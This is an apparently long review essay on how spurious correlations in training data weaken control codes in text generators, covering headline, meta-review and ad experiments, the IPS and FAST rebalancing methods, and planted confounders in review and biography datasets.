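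The meta-review example concerns a paper on making a neural network skim unimportant words. Its three reviewers scored it 7, 7 and 8. When the team requested a "weakness", the model wrote: "The reviewers agree that the paper is well written and the presentation is good." The classifier correctly identified this as a strength. The model could have used several criticisms from the reviews. The reviewers had called the idea simple and the contribution incremental, and one had complained that training was unstable.

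The same praise turned up under five of the nine codes. Under "decision" the model added a recommendation to accept the paper. Under "AC disagreement" it wrote that the area chair agreed with the reviewers, the opposite of what the code means. One of the reviews contains almost exactly the same words of praise, so here too the model seems to have copied from the context. The context clearly overrode the code, but this doesn't show that the model had learned to associate high ratings with praise, because a model that tends to copy in general could make the same mistake.

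For a web page selling furniture for events, the code "location" produced the search ad "Vineyard Estate Cross Back Chair - Mark II", which is the name of a chair. The page may not have been able to support this request, since the text taken from it mentions no location that an ad could truthfully have used. The page did offer wholesale prices and payment in instalments, but under the code for price the model simply listed the chairs, tables and tents in a wedding package.

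### Other explanations for the gaps

The headline result is the strongest of the three, because counting characters rules out errors in both the training codes and the scoring.

The mix of requests explains a little of the 25-point gap between factual and counterfactual requests. Most original headlines are long, so about 64% of the counterfactual requests were for short headlines, compared with 36% of the factual ones. If short headlines are harder to write for any article, the model would do worse on counterfactual requests even if it had learned nothing from the correlation. Chai and colleagues don't report separate results for "short" and "long", but an upper bound on this effect can be calculated from their overall figures. Suppose the model always succeeded with "long" and was equally good at "short" for every article. To reach 89.6% on factual requests, it would have to succeed with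 71% of the short requests. It would then score about 82% on counterfactual requests, compared with the actual 64.1%. The mix therefore explains at most eight of the 25 points, and the model's success must also have depended on the article.

But some articles may be harder to summarise briefly. A story about an organisation with a very long name is difficult to fit into 55 characters, and the original editor may have written a long headline for that reason. *LLMs for Customized Marketing Content Generation and Evaluation at Scale* (2025) describes a similar difficulty in an advertising system that uses Claude Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models. Most of its headlines were too long at first, even after the developers had tried various prompts. They blamed the search keywords that the ads were about, more than half of which had over 15 characters. They fixed the problem by having the model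 write twice as many headlines as needed and then shorten them in a second step.

The students' work suggests that this difficulty has limits, because for each article in the balanced test set, at least one student wrote a short headline and at least one wrote a long one. However, Chai and colleagues measured the gap on a different, randomly chosen set of articles, and they didn't record how hard the students found each article.

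The gap could also understate how much the model relied on the article. The predictor disagreed with the editor on 27% of the headlines, and in those cases the counterfactual request is the one that follows the correlation. A sharper test would request short headlines and compare the results for articles that usually get long ones with the results for articles that usually get short ones. Chai and colleagues had the predictions needed for this comparison but did not report it.

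Their choice of when to stop training may have made the problem worse. They kept the version of the model with the best ROUGE-1 score, which measures overlap with the original output. The code always matched the original output in that check, so a version that handled counterfactual requests well had no advantage.

#### Meta-reviews

The mix of requests is a much bigger problem for the meta-review result. About 1% of the factual requests are for "AC disagreement", because few of the original sentences are of this type. But nearly every test context also yields a counterfactual request for it, so it makes up about 12% of the counterfactual requests. The model had little chance to learn what the code means from 24 training examples of this type.

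If the model always failed on "AC disagreement" and its scores on the other eight types didn't depend on context, a score of 90% on factual requests would correspond to about 80% on counterfactual ones. The actual counterfactual score was 75%, so this type could account for up to about two thirds of the gap. Its actual share is unknown without separate results for each code.

The scoring was also least reliable for this type. Shen and colleagues trained a similar RoBERTa-base classifier on the same dataset. Its F1 score was 94 for "abstract" but only 55 for "AC disagreement". A classifier like this would probably reject some sentences that express disagreement.

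It could also count invented sentences of the right type as successes, such as a comment on a rebuttal not mentioned in the context. This would overstate control and lower the score of a model that didn't invent a rebuttal.

#### Search ads

The gap for ads is the smallest and the easiest to explain without any influence from the web page. The three least common appeals in the test data, "customer problem", "benefit" and "brand name", make up 12% of the factual requests and 36% of the counterfactual ones, if each test ad counts as one example. A model that succeeded with 35% of requests for these three and 82% of requests for the other six would get the reported scores of 76% on factual requests and 65% on counterfactual ones, even if the page made no difference. These two success rates are hypothetical, and the real ones may be quite different.

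The average page in the test data has 2.6 ads with different appeals, so a request for a price ad may be counterfactual for one ad and factual for another. Chai and colleagues don't explain how they counted such requests. If they counted them as counterfactual, some of the counterfactual requests were for appeals that an advertiser had already used successfully with that page, which would tend to raise the counterfactual score and narrow the gap.

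Errors in the training codes may also have contributed to the gap, because the classifier that assigned those codes also scored the generated ads. If it regularly mislabeled one appeal as another, the model could learn the error from the training codes and have its ads scored as correct for repeating it. When Chai and colleagues asked professional judges to sort the model's ads into the nine types, the judges' choice matched the code only 52% of the time, compared with 68% for the classifier. Some of this 16-point difference may reflect reasonable disagreement about what counts as, say, a benefit. Still, it is larger than the 11-point gap between factual and counterfactual requests, and the judges' results aren't reported separately for the two kinds of request.

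### Later tests

BART-base is small by current standards, and it is unclear whether the gap persists in newer models. A search found no later study that repeats this comparison of factual and counterfactual requests. The problem is well known, however, and *Controllable Text Generation for Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, mentions spurious correlations as an issue with control codes.

The closest later test is *Benchmarking and Improving Compositional Generalization of Multi-aspect Controllable Text Generation* (Zhong, Li and colleagues, 2024). It asked models for reviews with several attributes at once, such as a sentiment, a topic and a tense, after leaving some combinations out of the training data. A model with CTRL-style control codes could often combine codes in new ways, though less reliably than in familiar ones. When only one combination was missing from training, its average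 accuracy was 79% on seen combinations and 75% on unseen ones. When many more were missing, the figures were 78% and 70%.

Zhong and colleagues also tested LLaMA-2 and ChatGPT, two large language models of the time, by putting five examples in the prompt instead of training the models. In the harder version of the test, accuracy fell from 63% to 42% for LLaMA-2 and from 57% to 50% for ChatGPT. This problem differs from the one in Chai and colleagues' study because the models had no article or web page to work from, and the combinations missing from the examples they received may have appeared in their original training.

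Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024) studied rare combinations rather than missing ones in *Multi-Aspect Controllable Text Generation with Disentangled Counterfactual Augmentation*. Their generator was GPT-2-medium, another small model. They compared balanced training data with data in which seven out of ten news texts were negative. With the uneven data, average control was 0.3 to 6 percentage points worse for seven of the eight existing methods they tested. Most of the decline was in requests for positive news, and some methods got better at negative news. But they used the same seven-to-three ratio for every topic, so knowing a text's topic didn't help predict its sentiment. The result therefore points more to a shortage of positive examples than to a correlation between topic and sentiment.

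## Retraining on rebalanced data for the same three tasks

The gaps between factual and counterfactual requests have several possible causes, and testing a single model can't separate them. Changing the training data tests the role of the correlation between context and attribute more directly. If that correlation makes a model neglect its codes, a model trained without it should follow them more often. Chai and colleagues removed the correlation in two ways and retrained BART-base on each new dataset.

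### Resampling and self-training

The first method, inverse propensity score (IPS) resampling, uses the weights described earlier to randomly sample a new training set from the old one. Examples whose attribute is unusual for their context come up more often. The same example can appear several times, and IPS adds no new text.

The second method, feedback-aware self-training (FAST), has a model write the missing examples:

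1. Train a generator with control codes on the original data. This is the baseline model that produced the gaps.
2. For every training context, have the baseline write an output under each code except the one that matches the original. An article with a long headline gets a new short one, and an ad's web page gets eight new ads.
3. Check each new output with a rule or a classifier, and discard it if its attribute doesn't match the code.
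4. Add the remaining outputs to the original data and train again.

Counting characters was enough to check the headlines. For meta-reviews, the team used a RoBERTa-base classifier trained on labelled sentences from the same dataset. For ads, they reused the classifier, trained on 5,735 hand-labelled ads, that had assigned the original codes.

The check discarded 38% of the new headlines, 25% of the new meta-review sentences and 40% of the new ads. These rates are close to the baseline's failure rates on counterfactual requests in the earlier test (36%, 25% and 35%). This is expected because step 2 makes the same kind of request to the same model.

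FAST also enlarges the training set. Keeping 62% of the new headlines adds about 55,000 to the original 88,596. The meta-review dataset gets eight new sentences per context, and keeping three quarters of them makes it about seven times as large.

### How much correlation was left

To check that the methods worked as intended, Chai and colleagues measured how well a classifier could predict the attribute from the context in each training set.

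| Training set | Headlines | Meta-reviews | Search ads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 80% | 60% | 45% |
| After IPS | 52% | 18% | 11% |
| After FAST | 59% | 15% | 24% |
| Random guessing | 50% | 11% | 11% |

Both methods removed much of the correlation, and IPS reduced it almost to chance level for the headlines and ads. The first row makes the change look larger than it was, because accuracy on held-out examples was only 73%, 33% and 36%.

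With FAST, some of the fall follows directly from adding second headlines. When an article has both a short and a long headline, any length predicted from the article is wrong for one of them. Even a classifier that predicted the length of every original headline correctly would score only about 62% on the enlarged set. The remaining correlation comes from articles that still have only their original headline because the new one failed the check. These may well be the articles for which the baseline was least able to follow the code.

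IPS also changes how common each attribute is overall. It raises the share of short headlines from 35% to about half, and the share of "AC disagreement" sentences from 24 in 5,244 to about one in nine. A model might improve only because it sees more examples of a rare code. *Data Augmentations for Improved (Large) Language Model Generalization* (2023), which studies text classifiers, describes weights that avoid this problem. Each weight is the overall frequency of the label times that of the misleading feature, divided by the frequency of the two together. This breaks the link between them but leaves both overall frequencies unchanged. Chai and colleagues did not test such weights.

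### Control and quality after retraining

The next table shows control accuracy in per cent, then ROUGE-1, which measures how many words the output shares with a reference text. The last three rows cover methods that steer the model as it generates text.

| Method | Headlines | Meta-reviews | Search ads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 78.0 / 32.6 | 76.5 / 21.4 | 68.1 / 27.8 |
| IPS | 79.0 / 32.3 | 71.2 / 21.1 | 70.1 / 27.4 |
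| FAST | 82.5 / 32.5 | 87.1 / 21.9 | 80.5 / 28.1 |
| GeDi+x | 82.7 / 32.5 | 83.7 / 19.9 | 77.9 / 27.7 |
| GeDi | 78.5 / 31.7 | 74.9 / 17.3 | 83.3 / 23.2 |
| PPLM | 76.3 / 29.5 | 74.7 / 21.9 | 69.3 / 27.0 |

IPS improved control by one point for headlines and two for ads. The drop for meta-reviews may be due to chance, since the result varied widely between training runs (±6.8 points). IPS also slightly lowered ROUGE-1 in all three tasks. FAST improved control by 4.5, 10.6 and 12.4 points, with almost no change in ROUGE-1 for headlines and a small improvement in the other two tasks.

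For the article about the earthquake-warning app, both retrained models kept the short headline under 55 characters. IPS produced "Did Los Angeles' earthquake early warning system fail?" (54 characters). FAST produced "Did Los Angeles' ShakeAlertLA app fail? Not quite" (49 characters), which also answers the question.

FAST also did better on the well-liked paper about skimming. Under the code "weakness", it repeated the baseline's praise but added "but there are some concerns about the novelty of the approach". It still failed on "AC disagreement". For the furniture page, it found the payment terms that the baseline had missed under the code for price, but it still wrote the name of a chair under "location". Chai and colleagues chose the ad examples to show typical differences, which they note are not huge.

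The causal test requires separate results for factual and counterfactual requests, but Chai and colleagues report these only for the baseline. The baseline's success on factual requests can still serve as a rough benchmark, because removing the correlation should mainly raise success on counterfactual requests towards that level.

For headlines, FAST reached 82.5% across both kinds of request, compared with the benchmark of 89.6%. If the whole improvement came from counterfactual requests, their success rate rose by about nine points, leaving about 16 points of the original 25-point gap. This is approximate because the team measured the gap on other articles. For meta-reviews, FAST's 87.1% is close to the benchmark of 90%, and for ads, its 80.5% is above the benchmark of 76%. Removing the correlation does not readily explain why FAST did better on ads overall than the baseline did on factual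 requests, so FAST probably also improved control of the ads in some other way.

### Steering without rebalancing

GeDi+x matched FAST on headlines without any change to the training data. Chai and colleagues adapted it from GeDi, a method that steers a language model by comparing what it would write under different codes. GeDi+x chooses words according to

p_w(y|x,c) ∝ p(y|x,c) · p(c|y)^ω,

where ∝ means "proportional to". The first factor is the ordinary prediction from the article and the code. The second is an estimate of how strongly the text so far indicates the requested code, and ω sets how much this estimate counts. To obtain it, the program divides the text's probability under the requested code by the sum of its probabilities under all the codes, with the same article each time.

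When the user asks for a short headline, the second factor raises the probability of words that are more likely under "short" than under "long", given the article. It gives no boost to words that are equally likely under both. The method therefore amplifies whatever the model has already learned about the code.

The success of stronger steering suggests that the baseline had learned more about headline length than its outputs showed. It also weakens the causal argument, because if steering can restore as much control as rebalanced data, an improvement after rebalancing does not prove that the correlation caused the problem. The two findings are still compatible, since a correlation could lead a model to give the code too little weight, and steering could then compensate.

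The original GeDi combines a model that takes only the article as input with another that takes only the code. It had the highest automatic score for ads (±4.6 points), but its ROUGE-1 fell to 23.2, barely above the 22.9 of a model with no codes.

PPLM uses a classifier to adjust the generator's internal calculations at every word. Its scores are hard to compare with the others because it always chose the most probable next word, while the other methods tracked five candidate texts at once. When the baseline also chose the most probable word each time, its control of meta-reviews fell from 76.5% to 70%, so PPLM's 74.7% is an improvement of almost five points.

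The steering methods generate ads slowly. On one graphics processor, GeDi+x wrote eight ads per second and PPLM took more than two seconds per ad, while the baseline, IPS and FAST each wrote 150 per second. FAST takes longer to train, at 85 hours compared with 30 for the baseline, IPS and GeDi+x. Its faster generation makes up for the extra training time relative to GeDi+x after about 1.7 million ads, a modest number for a company whose training set has 6.6 million.

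### More examples and correct codes

Chai and colleagues repeated FAST without step 3, keeping every generated output whether or not it matched its code. Compared with normal FAST, control was 9 points lower for headlines, 7 for meta-reviews and 12 for ads. Control was then 73% for headlines, which is below the baseline, and about the same as the baseline for ads, so only meta-reviews kept part of the gain.

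In the unfiltered headline data, every article appears once with "short" and once with "long", so the article no longer predicts the code. But 38% of the generated headlines have the wrong length, which makes 19% of all the codes wrong. Balancing the codes was therefore not enough to improve control when many of them were wrong. Checking generated data also mattered in *CasualSynth* (2026), which has a language model write texts that must agree with a set of causal rules. Without its automatic check, the accuracy of the texts' content fell to 0.45 on a scale from 0 to 1.

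The amount of data also matters. In a smaller experiment, Chai and colleagues trained one model on 10,000 randomly chosen headlines and another on 10,000 chosen with IPS, with no duplicates in either set. Control was 71.9% with the random set and 74.2% with the IPS set, and ROUGE did not differ significantly. This is the clearest evidence for IPS, although the IPS set probably also contained more short headlines. The baseline trained on all 88,596 headlines reached 78.0%, about six points above the random set, compared with about two points for the IPS set.

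FAST adds tens of thousands of headlines with correct codes, so some of its benefit could come from the larger dataset. Researchers could test this by adding the same number of checked outputs generated under the original codes, which would enlarge the dataset but preserve the correlation. Chai and colleagues report no such comparison.

*Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (2020) studied classifiers for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Adding examples that people had edited to change the answer improved results on new kinds of text, but adding a similar number of ordinary examples worked just as well. The improvement was correlated with a greater variety of word sequences in the training data.

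The same question arises for MAGIC, Liu and colleagues' method for requests that combine a topic with a sentiment. For each training text, MAGIC samples another with the opposite sentiment. It then combines the topic features of one with the sentiment features of the other, which gives numerical representations of counterfactual texts without writing the texts themselves. MAGIC outperformed earlier methods when the training data were uneven, but also when they were balanced and there was no imbalance to correct.

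Larger and more recent models also depend on varied examples. Hubarava and Gao (2026), in *Taming CATS*, trained models with 1 to 14 billion parameters to simplify texts under control codes. The models learned to aim for a given reading level but were worse at shortening a text by a given amount. Hubarava and Gao attribute this to the training data, since the simplified sentences in three of their four datasets were about as long as the originals. FAST creates the kind of variation those datasets lacked, which could help a model learn what a code means even if the context had never predicted the attribute.

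The meta-review result fits this explanation because several sentence types were scarce in the original data, and FAST adds examples of every type the baseline can already write.

### When the same classifier filters and scores

Character counts measure headline length correctly, both in the filter and in the final score. In the other two tasks, the classifier that selected the outputs FAST trained on also scored the retrained model. If that classifier mistakes a certain phrase for a "benefit", for example, ads with the phrase pass the filter, the model learns to write more of them, and its score rises. The baseline could already learn some of these errors from the original ad codes, but with FAST they can also enter the training data through the filter.

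*Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), a survey of methods for making web pages more prominent in AI-generated answers, warns of this kind of circularity. It recommends using different models for writing and judging, and checking against human ratings.

To partly separate filtering from scoring, Chai and colleagues filtered the outputs with a weaker classifier, a logistic regression based on individual words, and kept the stronger one for scoring. Control was 86.1% for meta-reviews and 76.6% for ads. FAST kept about nine tenths of its gain for meta-reviews and about two thirds for ads. The smaller gain for ads could mean that the normal procedure benefits from errors shared by the filter and the scorer, but a less accurate filter would also let more wrong codes through.

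The human ratings are a more independent test. Five professional judges rated ads from the baseline, IPS and FAST, and sorted them into the nine types of appeal.

| Method | Good on all four points | Type matches the code |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 92.8% | 52.1% |
| IPS | 91.7% | 51.7% |
| FAST | 94.1% | 58.4% |

FAST's improvements over the baseline are statistically significant in both columns. Quality improved mainly because the share of ads with good language rose from 93.5% to 94.9%. The share without false claims was 99.4% for the baseline and 99.2% for FAST, a difference within the margin of error. IPS did no better than the baseline on control, and its language was worse.

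FAST's gain in control was 6.3 points according to the judges and 12.4 according to the classifier. Ordinary disagreement between the judges and the classifier could explain the whole difference, so the smaller figure does not prove that FAST exploited the classifier's errors. Suppose the judges agreed with the code for 68% of the ads that the classifier accepted and 18% of those it rejected, regardless of which model wrote them. The judges' scores would then be about 52% for the baseline and 58% for FAST, very close to the actual results. Still, for a user who sees the categories as the judges do, control would improve by about six points, and roughly two in five ads would still have the wrong appeal.

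Results for other control methods also depend heavily on the scorer. Lorandi and Belz tested GeDi's control of sentiment with three classifiers, and it scored 95.0%, 97.6% and 81.0%. The correlation between eight of their own results and the originally published ones was only 0.31. In the most extreme case, a method with a published score of 95.4% scored 50.5% in their test, about what guessing between two sentiments would achieve.

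*The Illusion of Control* (Bing and Shao, 2026) shows that an internal check can fail completely. Bing and Shao studied generators that represent the requested attributes as a list of numbers, and searched for numbers that the system's own classifiers would label with those attributes. The search succeeded, but accuracy measured by separate classifiers on the finished reviews was between 41% and 47%, close to the 42.5% expected from guessing, and much of the text was repetitive or off topic. FAST is less exposed to this failure because it filters finished text, and the human ratings confirm that part of its gain is real.

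### Why IPS gained so little

IPS removed most of the measured correlation but hardly improved control, which casts some doubt on the view that the correlation was the main cause of the failures. Chai and colleagues offer several explanations.

Chai and colleagues suspect that repeated examples led the model to memorise. If IPS balanced the nine types of meta-review sentence exactly, each of the 24 "AC disagreement" sentences would appear about 24 times. Sampling would also omit about 37% of the original examples from a new dataset of the same size, even if all examples had equal weights. In the printed outputs for the paper on skimming, IPS was the only method to produce a suitable sentence under "AC disagreement", and Chai and colleagues saw the same tendency in other examples. But its sentence under "suggestion" was repetitive, recommending both a more comprehensive exploration of the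 method's benefits and a more comprehensive evaluation of them.

IPS gives extra weight to mislabelled examples, which may also have hurt results on the ads task and perhaps on the meta-reviews. This can't explain why headlines, whose codes are exact, gained only one point.

The small gain may also have a theoretical explanation. *Data Augmentations for Improved (Large) Language Model Generalization* argues that reweighting can require more data than counterfactual examples do, particularly when the correlation is strong. Its analysis concerns classifiers, and the correlation between articles and headline length is fairly weak, so the argument may apply less here.

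Chai and colleagues also cite earlier research in which large pretrained models learned efficiently from a few counterexamples. If BART-base can do the same, giving those examples more weight would add little. But this explanation undermines their main claim, because a model that learns well from rare combinations should not be badly misled by the correlation. The main results suggest that the correlation causes some of the failures, but they do not show that it causes most of them.

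### Counterfactual examples in later work

Several studies from 2025 and 2026 use counterfactual examples, mostly to train models that classify or judge text. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) combines the two approaches that Chai and colleagues compared. A large language model edits one sentence of a pair as little as possible to change how the two are related, and training then uses a balanced sample. *CoBA* (2025) breaks a text into simple statements, changes some of them to counter several biases at once, and uses a language model to turn the result back into prose.

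*Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges* (2026) uses the procedure closest to FAST to train small language models to decide whether an answer meets a given criterion. One model writes an answer that should get the opposite verdict from the original, and another compares the two answers in both orders. The pair enters the training data only if both comparisons agree with the original label. This filter is stricter than FAST's single check because it also rejects pairs when the judgement depends on which answer comes first.

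None of these filters ensures that only the intended attribute changed. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) addresses this problem in reward models, which score answers during preference training. It has a language model improve or worsen an answer in one respect, such as accuracy. Because the edit may also change irrelevant features, the paper adds pairs of equally good answers that differ in such features and labels them as ties, so the reward model learns to ignore the differences.

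FAST has no equivalent safeguard. Its counterfactual outputs come from the baseline, which learned from the original data. If short headlines in those data were usually sensational, the baseline may write sensational short headlines for sober articles, and a filter that only checks length in characters will accept them. The new training set would be better balanced for length but could repeat the side effect across many more kinds of article. The filter would also accept short headlines that contain false claims. Chai and colleagues suggest that a future version should also discard outputs the context doesn't support.

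## Experiments with correlations planted in reviews and biographies

To measure side effects such as unrequested sensational headlines, researchers need to know which attributes occurred together in the training data and how often. They can ensure this by planting a correlation themselves, selecting training examples in which two attributes usually occur together. They then train a model on these examples and test whether it still combines the two attributes when a user asks for only one.

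Planting a correlation removes much of the guesswork in the headline tests, because researchers choose how strong the correlation is and can build a test set in which the two attributes are independent.

One drawback of planted correlations is that they can be much stronger than natural ones. In the best-known experiments of this kind, at least 90% of the training examples follow the planted pattern. The correlation in the headline data was far weaker and came from many small clues, while a planted one usually involves a single feature with two values. A model that fails on planted data may therefore still work on natural data. A fix tested on a known feature may also be hard to use when researchers don't know which feature is responsible.

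### Two datasets with a known confounder

Hu and Li planted one correlation in reviews from Yelp, a website where customers rate businesses, and another in a collection of online biographies. In the Yelp data, 90% of the restaurant reviews were positive and 90% of the reviews of other businesses were negative.

In the biographies, the user controls the gender of the person described, and the confounder is occupation. One group of occupations includes nurses, dietitians and paralegals, and the other includes rappers, DJs and surgeons. In 95% of the examples, a woman has an occupation from the first group or a man has one from the second.

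The training sets contained 510,000 reviews and 43,000 biographies, each cut to at most 20 tokens (words or pieces of words). Because labelling a whole dataset is expensive, Hu and Li kept the confounder labels for only 10,000 reviews (the type of business) and 3,000 biographies (the occupation group). Most of these labelled examples also followed the planted correlation, and only about 1,000 of the reviews and 150 of the biographies went against it.

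Examples that broke the pattern were much more common in the full training sets, with about 51,000 reviews and 2,150 biographies. A shortage of examples is therefore unlikely to explain a side effect on Yelp.

### A model with a hidden confounder

The type of business only partly explains the connection between sentiment and the rest of a review. Hu and Li also mention the restaurant's popularity and the customer's tastes, which datasets seldom record. They represent all such influences with a latent variable z, a list of numbers that the model has to infer. The business label provides partial information about z.

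Their system has two main parts, an encoder and a decoder, both built on the 117-million-parameter version of GPT-2, a small language model. The encoder estimates z from a finished review, its sentiment and, where available, the type of business. The decoder is then trained to reconstruct the review from the sentiment and z. Together they form a variational autoencoder, a network that learns to compress examples into a few numbers and rebuild them.

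To write a new review, the program draws a random value of z and gives it to the decoder with the requested sentiment. The value comes from a small separate network trained to reproduce the distribution of z across the whole training set. Because the draw doesn't depend on the requested sentiment, positive and negative reviews get the same mix of subjects. This approximates the intervention formula described earlier.

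During training, the encoder can infer a review's sentiment from its text and store it in z, which lets the decoder ignore the separate sentiment input. A random z would then determine the sentiment of a new review, regardless of the sentiment the user requested. Hu and Li add three training objectives to prevent this. For each one, the model takes a training review, keeps its z, switches the sentiment and writes a counterfactual version.

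1. A sentiment classifier should recognise the new sentiment in the counterfactual review.
2. The encoder should infer nearly the same z from the counterfactual review as from the original.
3. If the type of business is known, the model should be able to predict it from the z of the counterfactual review.

The first objective makes the decoder use the sentiment input. The second discourages the encoder from storing sentiment in z, and the third encourages it to keep the type of business there. Training then combines everything in one score,

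L = L_base + γ_a L_a + γ_z L_z + γ_b L_b,

where L_base rewards accurate reconstruction, the other three terms correspond to the three objectives in order, and each weight γ is either 0.5 or 1.

The first objective relies on a classifier that learned sentiment from the same biased reviews and correctly classified only 83% of the reviews in a balanced test set.

### Better control with a worse side effect

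The next table gives control accuracy, bias and perplexity for 10,000 texts from each model. Bias is how often the type of business or occupation matches the requested attribute, and 50% means no bias. Here, GeDi steers the ordinary model with a second model trained with the confounder labels.

| Model | Yelp: control / bias / perplexity | Biographies: control / bias / perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 79.1% / 78.7% / 50.4 | 95.5% / 84.7% / 17.0 |
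| Ordinary model with confounder labels | 80.3% / 78.9% / 50.8 | 93.3% / 72.3% / 18.5 |
| GeDi | 80.9% / 74.3% / 83.2 | 86.0% / 75.2% / 27.8 |
| Causal model, first objective only | 91.1% / 89.2% / 54.1 | 97.3% / 70.1% / 29.4 |
| Full causal model | 96.3% / 59.8% / 51.3 | 99.2% / 62.4% / 32.0 |

The ordinary models seem to have learned almost the entire planted correlation. Their measured bias is lower than the planted 90% and 95%, but the classifiers used to measure it were right only 85% of the time for businesses and 90% for occupations. If a model reproduced the Yelp correlation exactly, the measured bias would be 0.9 × 0.85 + 0.1 × 0.15, or 78%. The same calculation gives 86% for the biographies, and both values are close to the measured ones. The calculation assumes that the classifiers are equally accurate on generated and real texts, which is uncertain.

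The biographies had the stronger correlation, yet the ordinary model produced the requested gender 95.5% of the time. A strong correlation can therefore cause a severe side effect without often making the model miss the requested attribute. Control was probably harder on Yelp because the first 20 tokens of a review may describe a visit without giving a verdict, while a biography can show gender with a single pronoun. A model trained on such review openings will write some that express no clear sentiment.

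The full causal model improved control on Yelp by 17 points and reduced bias from 78.7% to 59.8%. A score of 50% would mean no bias, so the model removed about two thirds of the bias in both datasets. The rest remained even though Hu and Li knew what the confounder was and had labels for some examples.

The version with only the first objective reached 91.1% control accuracy on Yelp, 12 points above the ordinary model, but its bias rose to 89.2%. The biased classifier is probably the cause. If it associates restaurants with positive sentiment, the generator can score well with the classifier by writing about restaurants more often. A developer who measured only control accuracy would miss the increase in bias.

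With the biographies, however, the same version had better control and less bias than the ordinary model. The gender classifier was right for 91% of a balanced test set, so it probably relied less on the confounder. Whether stronger control worsens a side effect seems to depend on which features the classifier has learned to use.

#### Fluency and human ratings

On Yelp, the full model's perplexity was almost the same as the ordinary model's. On the biographies, perplexity rose from 17.0 with the ordinary model to 32.0 with the full model, while real biographies scored 18.0. The increase seems to come mainly from how the causal model learns and generates. Writing about more male nurses and female surgeons might also raise perplexity, because those combinations are rarer and harder to predict, but this explains little of the rise. The ordinary model with confounder labels and the causal model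 with only the first objective had similar bias, at 72.3% and 70.1%, yet their perplexities were 18.5 and 29.4.

Human raters noticed a much smaller difference. For each dataset, three people judged 100 sentences from the full causal model and 100 from the ordinary model with confounder labels. They rated the causal model's fluency 3.85 out of 5 on Yelp and 4.25 on the biographies, compared with 3.90 and 4.43 for the ordinary model.

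The raters also confirmed the main result. On Yelp, they found 97% control and 56% bias for the causal model, compared with 80% and 73% for the other model. On the biographies, they found 99% and 60%, compared with 96% and 82%. The 82% bias is almost ten points higher than the classifier's 72.3%, so giving an ordinary model the occupation labels may help less than the automatic result suggests.

#### Rewriting an existing sentence

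Hu and Li also used the model to change the sentiment of a review without changing anything else. The encoder infers z from the original, and the decoder writes a new version from that z and the opposite sentiment. A complaint about a shop should become praise for a shop, but if the model has learned the correlation, it may write about a restaurant instead.

On the biased Yelp data, the full model produced the requested sentiment 77.0% of the time, with a bias of 61.4%. With only the first objective, the figures were 75.0% and 67.8%. Two earlier methods kept much more of the original wording, mainly because they often returned the sentence unchanged. One had a slightly lower bias than the full model, at 60.2%, but produced the requested sentiment only 35.3% of the time. Low bias is therefore informative only alongside control accuracy, because a method can achieve it by changing very little.

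On a standard set of restaurant reviews with no planted correlation, the full model achieved the new sentiment 91.9% of the time, compared with 87.1% for the version with only the first objective and 87.9% for the best earlier method. The second and third objectives seem to improve control even when there is no difference between business types to correct for. Some of the gain on the biased data may come from this general improvement.

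Hu and Li also suggest that inverse propensity weighting, with estimates from their causal model, could correct already trained language models, but they leave this to later work.

### Uneven sentiment in the news

Some correlations occur in datasets without being planted. Liu and colleagues point out that in AG News, a collection of news texts sorted by topic, items about world affairs and business tend to be negative because they often cover topics such as war and inflation. A model trained on this collection therefore has fewer examples of positive world news to learn from.

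The experiment with the model MAGIC planted a seven-to-three imbalance, much milder than those in the Yelp and biography data. MAGIC also had a different task, which was to meet requests for a sentiment, a topic and inoffensive language at the same time. It learned these attributes from three separate datasets of film reviews, news and online comments. Because the user requests all three attributes, the experiment measures whether the model can produce unusual combinations, but not whether it makes unrequested changes.

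#### How MAGIC builds counterfactual vectors

MAGIC converts each news text into two vectors, or lists of numbers, one for its topic and one for its sentiment, and represents the text by their sum. Combining vectors from different texts works only if topic and sentiment are properly separate, and Liu and colleagues use three training objectives to separate them:

- Each vector must allow a classifier to predict its own attribute.
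- If MAGIC replaces a story's sentiment vector with one from a story on another topic with the same sentiment, the decoder must still be able to reconstruct the original story.
- If MAGIC replaces the sentiment vector with one of the opposite sentiment, the sum must lie close to the average of real texts with the new combination.

MAGIC then balances its training with the counterfactual vectors and its extra sampling of texts with the opposite sentiment. When a user asks for a combination, it creates more vectors for that combination and searches for those that best satisfy all the requests.

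#### Results with balanced and uneven data

MAGIC's average control was 92.9% with balanced training data and 92.6% with uneven data. PriorControl, the best of the earlier methods, fell from 92.2% to 86.2%. Control differed greatly between combinations, which the averages don't show. The next table shows how often requests for business news produced texts on that topic, based on 175 texts per entry.

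| Requested combination | PriorControl, balanced | PriorControl, uneven | MAGIC, balanced | MAGIC, uneven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative business news | 96.9% | 71.6% | 91.5% | 93.4% |
| Positive business news | 73.1% | 42.1% | 68.0% | 64.8% |

PriorControl's texts for positive business news, a rare combination in the uneven data, were about as positive as with balanced data, but far fewer were about business. Many of its texts for negative business news were also off topic, though that combination was not rare. A shortage of positive examples therefore can't fully explain the decline in topic accuracy.

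MAGIC was much less sensitive to the imbalance, but it did worse on positive business news than on negative business news even with balanced data. ChatGPT (GPT-3.5), given only a few examples in its prompt, showed a similar difference, with 70.5% of its positive business texts on the requested topic and 86.0% of its negative ones. Both models may have learned from earlier training that business news is usually negative. Or the topic classifier may have learned the same association from AG News, its training data, and may not recognise positive business news as business news.

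Tests with parts of MAGIC removed suggest that much of its lead comes from a better search for the requested combination, more than from balancing the training data. Without counterfactual vectors in training, average control with uneven data fell from 92.6% to 90.5%, and without the extra sampling as well, it fell to 88.5%. Without the additional vectors when generating text, it fell to 86.9%, barely above PriorControl.

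Human raters agreed that MAGIC handled the uneven data better. On a scale from 1 to 5, they gave it an average of 3.80 for expressing the requested attributes, compared with 3.44 for PriorControl. With balanced data, the scores were almost equal, at 3.84 and 3.82. MAGIC's perplexity was higher in both cases, but the raters found the text from the two methods about equally fluent.

### Larger models and the word "ambiance"

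GPT-2 dates from 2019, and a larger model might be less affected by a planted correlation because it has already learned a good deal about reviews before fine-tuning. Two later studies planted a correlation in the fine-tuning data of larger models. Both used a simpler task than writing, which was to rate the sentiment of a restaurant review from 0 to 4.

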